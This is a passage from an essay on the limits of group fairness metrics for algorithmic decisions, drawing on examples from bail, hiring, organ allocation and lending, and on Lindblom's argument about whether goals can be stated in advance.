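Risk-based detention locks people up for what they might do. Critics argue that the state then stops treating people as responsible for their own choices. They also object that defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores, that detention harms communities where many people are already in prison, and that the tools may delay deeper reform. Narayanan does not say which of these objections succeed, but he complains that they have received too little attention because the racial gap has dominated the debate.

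Narayanan also cites a study in which Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short jail stay is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Narayanan accepts that other methods might give different results. But if these results are roughly right, a court that equalised its error rates would only spread unjustified detention more evenly.

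Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between comparative and non-comparative claims of justice to explain what fairness metrics leave out. A worker's claim to the same pay as a colleague who does the same job is comparative. An innocent defendant's claim to go free is non-comparative, because it doesn't depend on how the court treats everyone else. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to everybody without considering the facts of any case. The judge satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, because the rates that both metrics compare are zero in every group, but violates every prisoner's right to due process.

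Passing a group metric therefore never establishes that a system is just. Other numbers can help with wrongs of this kind, such as the total number of people a court detains needlessly or the results of Stevenson and Mayson's survey. Narayanan wants more quantitative work of this kind, as long as researchers are open about the values that go into it.

### Hiring tools that may not work

Many employers screen applicants with software that scores recorded video interviews or simple games, such as one that tests how long a person waits before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knew in 2025, none had let independent auditors check whether the scores predict how well people do the job. The few outside tests were not encouraging. A tool called Retorio gave the same interview performance a much higher score when journalists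 added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face.

A tool that chose people at random, like the bank that tossed a coin, could pass a bias audit. The employer in the hiring example hired 70 of 200 applicants, and 56 of those hired were qualified. If it had instead drawn 70 names by lot, it would have hired about 35% of the qualified and 35% of the unqualified applicants in each group. Demographic parity and equalised odds would both hold, apart from chance variation, but only about 25 of the 70 hires would be qualified. Predictive parity would fail, because half of Group A's hires and a fifth of Group B's would be qualified, so an auditor who also checked that metric would have a reason to look further.

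Narayanan thinks these tools do harm even when their results don't differ between groups, because it is demeaning for applicants to have to work out how to get past a machine. Employers use the tools mostly to fill lower-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. A metric that covers one system at a time cannot show that difference. He calls fairness adjustments to the tools "a bandage for a bandage" and suspects that the tools distract employers from their poor hiring methods.

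Narayanan admits that it is hard to test whether such adjustments delay better reforms or are merely ineffective. He also lists some successes, which he credits to public scrutiny and legal pressure. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening system that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool that might have flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He says such cases are few, though he offers no systematic count.

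### Political choices presented as technical ones

In 2016 Amazon used data to decide which American neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. The company said it considered only cost and efficiency, but white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Narayanan thinks segregation, income differences and shopping habits probably all influenced the result. He considers it unjust to minimise costs in a way that perpetuates those inequalities, but finds it much less clear how far Amazon should go to correct them, or who should decide.

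Choosing a metric would not settle whether Amazon's service is fair. Demographic parity would require Amazon to serve equal shares of black and white residents, but its current service might already satisfy a metric that compared only neighbourhoods with similar delivery costs. Narayanan says researchers could devise a definition of fairness to support almost any answer.

Narayanan's broader charge is that technical fairness work can become "a back door for values". Redistribution is highly partisan in the United States. If advocates present it as correcting an algorithm, or as enforcing existing discrimination law, they seem to avoid the political argument, but someone still has to decide how strong the correction should be. Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness adjustments might be affirmative action in disguise, and would meet resistance once people recognised this. Narayanan therefore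 wants the debate to take place in democratic politics, which for him includes general public discussion as well as elections. He adds that even a brilliantly argued fairness criterion will provoke fierce opposition if the public finds it unacceptable.

This argument combines a claim about openness with a claim about authority. The reviews of published research support the claim about openness, since many papers on bias gave no clear ethical reasons. The claim about authority is harder to accept without limits. Public opposition can make a policy difficult to carry out without making it wrong, and one purpose of discrimination law is to protect minorities from unsympathetic majorities. A company's default policy also stays in force while the public debates. Amazon's original map also reflected a value judgement that nobody had voted for, that only cost mattered.

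### Ideal and nonideal theory

Fazelpour and Lipton trace many of the field's difficulties to a method it shares with ideal theory in political philosophy. John Rawls divided the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory sets out the principles of a just society, assuming that conditions are favourable and nearly everyone complies with those principles. Nonideal theory deals with what to do when there is a history of injustice and many people do not comply. Rawls put ideal theory first because he thought it supplied both a target and a standard for judging existing institutions.

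Sahlgren explains in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* that many later philosophers rejected that order. Amartya Sen argued that people can tell that one arrangement is more just than another without knowing what perfect justice would be. Knowing it might not help, because two arrangements can fall equally short of it in different ways. Charles Mills objected that theories that start from an imagined just society tend to leave out actual oppression and its effects.

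According to Fazelpour and Lipton, most fairness research is small-scale ideal theory. Researchers imagine a fair decision system and choose some parity that would hold in it. They then treat the distance from parity as the amount of unfairness and adjust the algorithm to reduce that distance.

The same distance from demographic parity can have very different causes. American universities admit disproportionately many Asian students compared with white students, despite a history of discrimination against Asian people. They admit disproportionately few black students, largely because of a history of discrimination against black people. Both cases violate demographic parity, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

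Reducing the gap that a metric measures can also defeat the metric's purpose. In 2018 Lipton and two colleagues used data on graduate admissions in computer science to study systems that must satisfy demographic parity without considering an applicant's sex. Such a system favours applicants with features that are more common among women, such as an interest in human-computer interaction. It reaches parity, but mostly helps women in fields that already have many women. Women who apply to study machine learning, where there are fewer women, are worse off because they resemble the typical male applicant.

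Measuring a disparity also does not establish who should correct it. If poor schools left one group with fewer qualifications, a hiring gap does not prove that the employer discriminated, and its size does not determine how much the employer should do. Fazelpour and Lipton interpret the impossibility theorems as showing that a decision maker acting alone cannot remove every disparity at once, because it controls only its own decisions, while base rates reflect what many other people and institutions have done. On this reading, the decision maker needs more than an ideal of parity to decide which disparity to tackle first.

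Sahlgren accepts many of these criticisms but denies that ideal and nonideal theory are rivals. Physicists learn from models without friction, and researchers can similarly assume accurate data and honest officials to work out what a principle requires. Theories can be more or less ideal in several respects, and Sahlgren thinks decision makers should use more than one kind.

Some of the nonideal approaches Sahlgren describes also need metrics. A decision maker who follows Sen would rank the available systems, which requires a measure of unfairness but doesn't require unfairness to reach zero. Another approach keeps parity as a long-term goal and asks which steps towards it are feasible and acceptable now, as Schwöbel and Remmers do with company boards. A third asks what an employer owes when other employers discriminate. It might owe only its usual share, have to make up for what the others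 fail to do, or owe nothing. Sahlgren warns that people who make purely practical compromises can lose sight of the ideal.

His reply supports using metrics to compare and plan, but it doesn't justify inferring a bigger injustice from a bigger gap, which was the inference Fazelpour and Lipton mainly criticized. They also accept some role for ideals. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they treat an ideal as a hypothesis about how to solve an actual problem, which people should revise if it doesn't work.

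### When a metric becomes a target

In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) examine the use of fairness metrics as constraints, which are conditions a system must satisfy. They argue that a metric can be a good sign of unfairness but stop being one once someone adjusts the system to satisfy it.

Suppose a hospital uses a test to decide who gets preventive treatment for a deadly disease. The treatment has severe side effects, so it harms people who don't need it. Each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would develop the disease, but the test works better for Group A.

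| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, among the 100 who would become ill | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Treated, among the 900 who would not | 90 | 90 | 90 |

At first the true positive rate is 90% in Group A and 60% in Group B, so equalised odds fails. Lowering the threshold for Group B would help more of its future patients, but it would also give more healthy people the side effects. The hospital can instead make the test less useful for Group A. It follows the test for a random 62.5% of Group A's patients and treats a random one in ten of the rest, whatever their results. Group A's true positive rate falls to 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6, and its false positive rate stays at 0.1. Hardt and colleagues' method for enforcing equalised odds uses this kind of randomisation when the predictions are better for one group.

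Equalised odds now holds and, because the base rates are equal, so do demographic parity and predictive parity. But 30 people in Group A have lost treatment they needed, and nobody in Group B has gained anything. The original gap was a warning that the test worked badly for Group B, perhaps because the disease causes different symptoms in them. Closing the gap removed that warning without improving the test. The hospital needed better medical evidence about Group B, which no choice of threshold can provide.

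The result can differ when people compete for a fixed number of places. If an employer can interview only 50 applicants, an interview lost by someone in Group A may go to someone in Group B. Weerts and colleagues think this transfer might be justified as compensation for past injustice, though deciding by lottery still conflicts with the idea that similar people should get similar decisions.

Whether parity is a good target also depends on how the gap arose. If biased managers have taken about five points off every woman's appraisal score, lowering the threshold for women by five points would correct the error. But suppose a disease is equally common in two groups and harder to detect in one. Equal treatment rates would require doctors to treat more people in that group without knowing which ones are ill. Demographic parity seems a reasonable measure in both cases, because the true rates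 are equal, yet enforcing it helps only in the first. These invented examples show how a target can fail, but not how often it does.

### Metrics as diagnostics

Narayanan has doubts about metrics but would not abandon them. He, Barocas and Hardt say that metrics are at best diagnostics that may alert people that a decision-making system is discriminatory, and that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. Fazelpour and Lipton also call many of them "useful diagnostics".

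The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* suggests how an investigation might proceed. In the hiring example, the employer hired 50% of applicants from Group A and 20% from Group B. An investigator could first ask whether the employer deliberately used stand-ins for group membership, such as applicants' names. If it did not, she could ask whether its criteria serve its aims. A requirement that is unrelated to the job and excludes mostly Group B is hard to defend, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

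If the criteria do serve the employer's aims, the investigator has to ask whether those aims are acceptable. An employer could treat applicants consistently while selecting for willingness to accept very low pay, which has little to do with merit. She also has to consider whether the employer should make allowances for past injustice that left fewer people in Group B qualified. The gap in hiring rates is a reason to ask these questions, but it is not enough to answer them.

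Metrics used this way avoid much of the harm in the hospital example, because a gap leads to an investigation instead of an automatic adjustment. They can still give false reassurance, as the random hiring tool and the judge who denied everyone parole show. It may also be hard to stop a diagnostic from becoming a target. If a regulator fined every company with a gap above five points, companies would adjust their systems to stay below it, even if the regulator called the number a diagnostic. Vendors have commercial reasons to do the same. Fazelpour and Lipton quote the hiring company Pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on demographic parity alone.

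### What a stated goal would fix

Schwöbel and Remmers agree with some of this criticism. They deny that a technological approach can count as a "solution" by itself. They say demographic parity has no value of its own and matters only if it helps change the social conditions behind unequal outcomes.

Several of the objections therefore apply only to metrics used without a stated goal. An employer that promised a real chance to everyone who can do the job would have to check whether the balloon game identifies those people. A university that wanted more women in machine learning would not be satisfied with parity achieved by admitting more women elsewhere. Stating which discrimination a goal is meant to remedy would also distinguish the two comparisons between groups of students.

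Goodhart's law is a problem even for a decision maker that starts with a clear goal. The hospital might want to protect Group B as well as it protects Group A, and reasonably choose equalised odds to measure progress. It would still do harm if it let engineers satisfy the metric by any means. Judging the intervention by how far it advances the goal, which is Schwöbel and Remmers's second requirement, would reveal the mistake, because nobody in Group B is better protected.

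Group metrics cannot settle fairness, however clearly someone states the goal, for two reasons. First, they miss wrongs done equally to everyone. A court could state the goal of detaining only people whose detention is justified, but equal error rates would not show that it had met that goal.

The second objection concerns authority, and it applies to written goals as much as to formulas. If Amazon published its aims for same-day delivery, customers could criticise them, but publication would not give Amazon the right to decide how much past injustice to correct. Weerts and colleagues raise the same doubt about engineers and recommend that engineers disclose the moral reasons for their design choices. Schwöbel and Remmers want ethicists and stakeholders to debate the goal, while Narayanan would leave it to the wider public. He too wants institutions that use algorithms to state their goals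 in terms the public can understand, but he follows Lindblom in doubting that they can do so before comparing actual policies.

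## Whether goals can be stated before the options are known

The best-known argument against fixing goals in advance comes from Lindblom (1959), *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, which imagines a government official who has to make policy on inflation. Under the textbook approach, which Lindblom called the root method, the official would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings. He would decide how much of each value he would trade for any other, then compare all possible policies, from abolishing markets to abolishing controls. Under the branch method, or "successive limited comparisons", he would aim to keep prices level, allow for a few other goals and ignore the rest. Lindblom thought officials actually used the branch method.

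Part of Lindblom's case against the root method was that nobody could do all the research and arithmetic it requires. Computers have weakened that part, because a model can now estimate the results of thousands of policies. The other part concerns the values themselves. Someone who puts one value ahead of another in one decision may do the opposite in the next, where choosing the first means giving up more of the second. Lindblom therefore thought that people could say how much they cared about speed compared with accuracy, for instance, only "in terms of particular policies". Officials find out what their values are by choosing between policies directly. They consider a policy good when they can agree on it, even if they disagree about its purpose.

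### How the price of a goal changes the choice

Suppose the employer in the hiring example will hire a fixed total of 70 people and can move places from Group A to Group B five at a time. Group B has only four qualified applicants left after the first 20 hires, so each move reduces the number of qualified hires by more than the one before.

| Hires from A and B | Gap in hiring rates | Qualified hires | Qualified hires lost by the last move |
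|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 20 | 30 points | 56 | – |
| 45 and 25 | 20 points | 55 | 1 |
| 40 and 30 | 10 points | 52 | 3 |
| 35 and 35 | 0 points | 48 | 4 |

An employer that had declared the gap more important than the number of qualified staff would have to choose the bottom row, and one that had declared the opposite would have to choose the top row. Many employers would want neither, because they would give up one qualified hire to close ten points of the gap, but not four.

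A defender of advance planning could reply that the employer should have stated a rate of exchange instead of a ranking. If it would give up two qualified hires for every ten points cut from the gap, it would stop at the second row. But the rate may also change with the size of the gap and the job. An employer might give up three qualified hires to cut the gap from 30 points to 20 but not from 10 to 0, because a small gap troubles it less. It would probably set a different rate for surgeons than for shop assistants. A long enough formula could cover all of this, but the employer would have to look at many tables like this one before it could write the formula.

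This is a good argument against fixing weights in advance, but it has less force against stating a purpose. Lindblom allowed that people can describe their values "roughly and vaguely" without reference to a policy. Before seeing any table, the employer can say that it needs people who can do the job and wants applicants from both groups to have a real chance. That isn't specific enough to determine which row to choose, but it rules out a lottery, as well as an entry test that is unrelated to the job and excludes mostly Group B. Schwöbel and Remmers ask for a goal of this kind, so Lindblom's argument does little to weaken their first requirement.

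Even a purpose can turn out to be incomplete. According to a study Narayanan describes, vaccinating the most socially active people while Covid vaccines were scarce would save vastly more lives than vaccinating the oldest. Someone whose stated goal was to save as many lives as possible might hesitate at that result and realize that they also wanted to protect the frail, or that they didn't want to reward people for taking risks. They would have held those values all along, but had no reason to mention them until somebody proposed a policy that went against them.

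### Narayanan's case for explicit goals

Narayanan uses Lindblom's article to argue that officials in traditional administrations settle values and policies together, usually as rules about which categories of people come first. Case workers then apply the rules with some discretion, and nobody has to write down how much one aim counts against another. He thinks many technologists believe government works differently, though he says traditional administrations never have. In their view, policy makers state their objectives, a computer finds the policy that best meets them, and another computer carries it out.

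A predictive system removes that option, because somebody has to tell the computer what to predict and how to rank the results. If officials have no principled way to choose the objective, Narayanan expects one of several bad outcomes. The most persistent party may get its goals adopted. Or officials may leave the choice to engineers, who lack the authority to make it in a public body and may choose whatever is technically convenient.

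He therefore wants explicit goals, even though he accepts Lindblom's account. The goals should be clear to the public, reflect a considered compromise, and be precise enough for engineers to program. He would have people work them out while the model is being built and tested, so that people can see the effects of each goal in practice. He also suggests combining predictions with the older kind of rule about categories.

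An objective that a computer can use may still leave the goal unstated. An engineer can program a system to predict five-year survival without anyone having said why the period should be five years. Narayanan's main example, organ transplantation, involves this choice of period.

### The British liver scheme

Narayanan says that algorithms for allocating organs have put the total number of lives, or years of life, saved ahead of other moral considerations, such as whether patients' own choices contributed to their illness. He thinks this large shift in medical ethics happened with little public awareness or debate. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues set out the evidence for one British scheme in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

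NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, introduced the scheme in 2018. It covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, which make up about half of all donor livers according to the British Liver Trust. For each liver, a computer gives the adults on the main waiting list a transplant benefit score:

benefit = (expected time alive in the next five years with this liver) − (expected time alive in the next five years without a transplant)

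The patient with the highest score gets the first offer of a liver. Before 2018, each liver went first to the local transplant centre, which usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient.

The official record suggests that the values were stated. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group set up in November 2013 had instructions to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The group compared the existing arrangements with three alternatives by simulating outcomes for the 1,287 patients registered in 2013. *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of NHS Blood and Transplant slides from shortly before the launch, gives the results.

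| Rule | Who comes first | Died, or became too ill and left the list | Expected years of life, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | Usually the local centre's sickest patient | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | Whoever would die soonest without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | Whoever would live longest after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | Whoever would gain the most time | 48 | 5,262 |

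The working group recommended the benefit option, which tied for the fewest deaths and did best on years of life. The group's instructions didn't say how to weigh these two aims if they conflicted, but benefit happened to do at least as well as every other option on both, so the group never had to decide how many years of life were worth one death. In this case, people could therefore state both aims in advance without running into Lindblom's problem.

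The aims also did not come strictly before the options. The slides show that officials had discussed different schemes with interested parties in 2010, and that a 2012 conference had concluded that a benefit scheme was the most appropriate. The people who wrote the 2013 instructions therefore knew roughly what the options were.

The scheme also contains rules that don't maximise anything. Children and patients in immediate danger have separate priority. Patients with certain rarer conditions have their own list, which the computer chooses for each liver with a probability of 3%, those patients' share of new registrations. So the designers were able to program some considerations other than total benefit, combining predictions and categories much as Narayanan recommends.

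His complaint about public debate is stronger. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that patient groups examined the proposal in 2014 and 2015, but reply that consulting people about one scheme is no substitute for a wide debate about the ethics behind many such schemes. The record contains no evidence that the wider public had such a debate.

### The five-year limit

The designers counted only the first five years after a transplant because their data went no further. Suppose an older patient would live one year without a transplant and ten with it, while a younger patient would live 2.5 years without it and 35 with it. Over a lifetime, the transplant would give the older patient nine more years and the younger patient 32.5. But Narayanan and colleagues report that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the first five years after a transplant. Using that figure for both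 patients, the older patient's counted benefit is 3.5 years and the younger patient's is two, so the older patient gets priority.

The limit also makes the first term of the formula nearly the same for everybody. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, meaning how soon patients would die without a transplant. This fits the earlier simulation, in which the need and benefit rules produced the same number of deaths and differed by less than 2% in years of life. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved more lives than the old one, but suspect that this is because it measures need better and covers the whole country.

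Three years before the launch, the patient representative Walmsley (2015) identified the problem in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*, her response on behalf of PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis. She agreed that benefit was the best principle but objected that the five-year limit underestimated what younger patients would gain. She also noted that the designers' modelling predicted fewer transplants for young people in their first year on the list.

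Her response is good evidence for stating goals. Because the aim and the formula were both written down, she could accept the aim and show that the formula failed to express it. But NHS Blood and Transplant kept the limit, which is evidence that a stated goal does little if nobody has to answer such an objection. The number of people harmed by the limit is disputed. A liver specialist told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant answered that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes.

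The goal itself came under review in 2025. The British Liver Trust explained the arguments for and against need, utility and benefit to patients, and invited patients to answer a survey. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for the scheme to consider quality of life. One patient who had waited more than three years wrote that by the second year they could only nap on the sofa. PSC Support's *NLOS* response to the draft findings that September shows that the reviewers favoured a score based on need, with measures that could include quality of life, and wanted to stop using age as an unadjusted factor. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that work to implement it would follow.

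Lindblom would have recognised the pattern of choosing a policy, living with it and then reconsidering the aim. But the aim may not have changed mainly because people discovered what they valued. Walmsley had already raised quality of life in 2015, so here patients knew what they valued and needed ten years to get it onto the agenda. Heart allocation has changed in a similar way. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that NHS Blood and Transplant decided in December 2026 to give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts, after doctors and families complained that children waited five times as long as adults.

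Working out goals along the way also depends on someone making the resulting changes. PSC Support complained in 2025 that adjustments to the liver scheme had still not taken effect, more than five years after advisers agreed on them.

### Moving between principles and cases

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed that people start from the moral judgements they are most confident about, rather than from principles, and then look for principles that would explain those judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever seems weaker. Rawls called the point at which principles and judgements fit together reflective equilibrium.

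The employer could begin with the principle that qualified applicants should have equal chances. It might then notice that it has been judging qualification by a degree that few people in Group B could afford, which seems unfair. It can change the principle, for example by adding that people should have a real chance to qualify, or it can keep the principle and decide that the degree was a poor measure of ability. Schwöbel and Remmers did something similar when they revised their goal for company boards.

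People who use this method learn from cases, as Lindblom's officials do, but unlike the officials they finish with a principle that others can criticise and apply to the next case. However, two careful people can reach different equilibria, and someone with an interest in the result can adjust the principle to fit it.

### Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in a divided society often agree on a result while disagreeing about the theory behind it, and that judges are wise to leave the theory unsettled. A hiring committee could vote unanimously to drop an irrelevant test, with one member motivated by merit, another by equality and a third by fear of lawsuits. Making them settle on a single goal first might prevent the agreement. In the liver simulation, people who cared most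 about deaths and people who cared most about years of life could likewise both support the benefit rule.

This kind of agreement works best for one decision at a time. An algorithm applies a rule to thousands of cases that the committee never discussed, and in some of them the members' reasons will support different decisions. If a second test predicts performance well but excludes mostly Group B, the member who cares about merit will want to keep it and the one who cares about equality may not. Their earlier agreement gives the engineers no guidance. Rejected applicants can also complain that they took no part in the agreement and can't challenge reasons that nobody has given.

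### Inferring a metric from choices

A third approach, metric elicitation, works backwards from people's choices, because people find it easier to choose than to explain. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues introduced it in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2019). The method assumes that a person has a formula in mind for judging a system but can't write it down. The researcher shows the person the results of two systems, asks which is better, and uses each answer to narrow down the formula.

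Suppose an employer cares about only two kinds of error, and judges a system by

cost = w × (qualified people rejected) + (1 − w) × (unqualified people hired)

where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. One system rejects 10 qualified people and hires 20 unqualified ones. The other makes 15 errors of each kind. An employer that prefers the second must have a w below 0.5, because it has accepted five more errors of the first kind to avoid five of the second. The next question offers a trade of 15 for five, which separates values of w below 0.25 from those above. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers fix w to within 0.01. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo extended the method in 2020 to cover differences between groups and how a person weighs them against overall performance.

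Researchers have tried such methods on people only occasionally. In 2022, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues built a working interface for metric elicitation and ran a user study. In a related experiment, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause asked participants to compare pairs of algorithms, and the researchers chose each question based on earlier answers. Demographic parity fitted people's choices best for predicting crime and for diagnosing skin cancer, even after the researchers explained the alternatives.

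Elicitation solves part of Lindblom's problem, since nobody has to state weights in the abstract. It also works for the employer that accepts the first move in the hiring table and refuses the next, because any fixed rate between one and three qualified hires for ten points is consistent with both answers. A fixed rate can't describe an employer that would give up three qualified hires to take ten points off a large gap but not off a small one. The method would then need a more complicated formula and more questions.

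Elicitation's larger limitation is that people can make the same choice, or favor the same metric, for different reasons. A biased manager's answers would also produce a precise formula. Elicitation is therefore a good way to find weights once people have agreed on a purpose, but a poor way to justify that purpose.

### The political and legal costs of candour

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt gave a reason for sometimes leaving goals unstated. When a society can't give a life-saving treatment to everyone who needs it, any open rule about who is denied it conflicts with the belief that every life is priceless. They argued that societies therefore tend to disguise such choices, or hand them to bodies like juries that don't have to give reasons. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which patients would get scarce kidney machines, partly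 by judging their worth to the community, and caused an outcry when its criteria became known. Calabresi and Bobbitt didn't recommend concealment as a general policy, and they counted honesty among the values at stake.

Narayanan and colleagues see the same temptation in the liver scheme. No committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking, and any number it chose would meet fierce objections. A formula that seems to come from the data makes it easier for the members to agree. Open debate can also be slow. They note that developing an American kidney allocation algorithm with public participation took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in use.

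In the United States, a written aim can also create legal risk. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat people differently because of race or sex, and since 1991 it has expressly forbidden them to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs for different groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few minority candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to liability. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that members of majority groups need no more evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim.

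Vague aims can fail too. When the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, one of its objections was that goals such as training future leaders were too hard to measure for judges to review. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about rules that are neutral as written but disadvantage one group. The order can't repeal Title VII, which expressly allows such claims. An American employer may therefore face legal risk both for ignoring a gap between groups and for how it tries to close it.

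These rulings matter for choosing a goal as well as for deciding whether to write it down. An employer whose goal is to "hire more people from Group B" invites a claim from applicants in Group A. The employer could defend the goal "remove requirements that don't predict performance" to either group, and it might close much of the same gap. Leaving a goal unwritten offers limited protection, because differential treatment is unlawful whether or not anyone records the reason, and opponents in a lawsuit can demand internal messages. The legal risk is a strong reason to take advice on how to word a goal, but it does little to justify having no goal on record.

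### Accountability to the people affected

The case for openness looks strongest to someone the system has passed over. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver, learned by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Narayanan and colleagues recount that her doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and that when she asked for an explanation she was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. The surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built a web calculator that let patients test the formula without following its statistics, and she used it to find out how the score treated younger people.

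But a calculator shows patients only their score. To argue that the score is wrong, they need to know what it was supposed to achieve, as Walmsley did when she objected to the five-year limit. They also need a way to appeal against their priority, which the scheme did not provide. PSC Support reports that the 2025 review recommended an appeals process, and argues that appeals can work only if patients can see and understand their own scores.

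## Whether meeting a metric advances the stated goal over time

A bank might set out to improve the finances of a disadvantaged group, choose demographic parity as its metric and meet it exactly. If many of the group's extra borrowers then defaulted, they would be left with debts they couldn't pay and worse credit records. The bank would still satisfy demographic parity, because the metric compares only the share of each group that gets loans.

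The standard metrics are static, meaning they judge a single round of decisions. Schwöbel and Remmers call their three-step procedure dynamic fairness modelling. Its last step is to model how decisions change people's situations over time, which requires more knowledge of how people and institutions behave than the other two steps.

### A lending model

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, set out a simple lending model that much of the later research builds on. Each of two groups has its own distribution of credit scores, and a higher score means a better chance of repaying. The bank chooses a selection policy, which gives the probability of a loan at each score in each group. Each loan then changes the borrower's score:

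expected score change = gain × P(repay) + loss × P(default)

In their experiment, Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. A borrower with a 50% chance of repaying can expect to lose 37.5 points, while one with an 80% chance can expect to gain 30. The break-even point is a two-thirds chance. People who are refused a loan keep their old score, so the average effect on a group is the sum of its borrowers' expected changes divided by the number of people in the group.

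If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank needs borrowers with at least an 80% chance of repaying to break even. Applicants whose chance is between two thirds and 80% would benefit from a loan on average, but the bank would expect to lose money on them. A fairness metric can help a disadvantaged group by pushing the bank to lend to these applicants, but it does harm if it pushes the bank to lend to people whose chance of repaying is well below two thirds.

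### When the metrics help and when they harm

Suppose 100 people from Group B apply for loans, and the bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants | Expected score change per loan | Bank's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 20 | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 30% | 40 | −82.5 | −2.5 |

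In Group A, 80% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 30% chance. A bank that cared only about profit would lend to 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B. If it has to satisfy a metric, it will look for the most profitable way to do so, which depends on the relative size of the groups. The table gives the share of Group B that gets loans and the change in the group's average score.

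| Rule | Group A twice as large as Group B | Group A nine times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20% get loans, +10.5 points | 20% get loans, +10.5 points |
| Demographic parity | 40% get loans, +12 points | 80% get loans, −12 points |
| Equal opportunity | 40% get loans, +12 points | 60% get loans, +4.5 points |

The bank can achieve demographic parity by lending less to Group A, more to Group B, or both. When Group A is only twice as large as Group B, the bank halves its lending rate in Group A to avoid making too many bad loans in Group B. When Group A is nine times as large, cutting lending there would lose too much profit, so the bank instead accepts losses from lending to people in Group B who will probably default. Demographic parity therefore raises the average score of the same 100 people in Group B in the first case and lowers it in the second.

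Liu and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. Both metrics can lead to improvement, stagnation (no change in the average score) or decline. Demographic parity causes decline when the disadvantaged group is small enough and lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its average score. Equal opportunity can also lead to too much lending, but it often leads to less than demographic parity does because it compares only people who would repay. If one group's scores are lower but have the same spread as the other's, demographic parity can cause decline in cases where equal opportunity causes improvement.

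Neither metric is better in every setting, however. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group when a profit-seeking bank lends to fewer people in that group overall but already approves a larger share of those who would repay. If inaccurate scores lead the bank to underestimate how many people in the group can repay, it starts out lending them too little, and a metric that increases lending is more likely to help.

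Profit-seeking alone never lowers a group's average score in this model, but only because Liu and colleagues assume that the bank loses money on any loan that would hurt the borrower. A lender that made money from late fees might not fit that assumption.

### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing black and white borrowers. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months.

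When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers. When a default cost ten times that profit, it did not, because the bank required about a 91% chance of repayment before lending and so lent cautiously to everyone. Equal opportunity and profit-seeking caused no decline in either case. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the bank's costs and the 75-point and 150-point score changes were assumptions, so the experiment doesn't show that demographic parity harmed any actual borrowers.

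Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank should use predictions of these effects directly if it can make them well. It could choose the policy that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, within a fixed limit on lost profit. In the example, it would lend to the top 40 people in Group B at a cost of 10 units, without refusing anyone in Group A it would otherwise have accepted. Schwöbel and Remmers like this approach because it starts from the goal and works backwards to the policy.

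### Benefits to later generations

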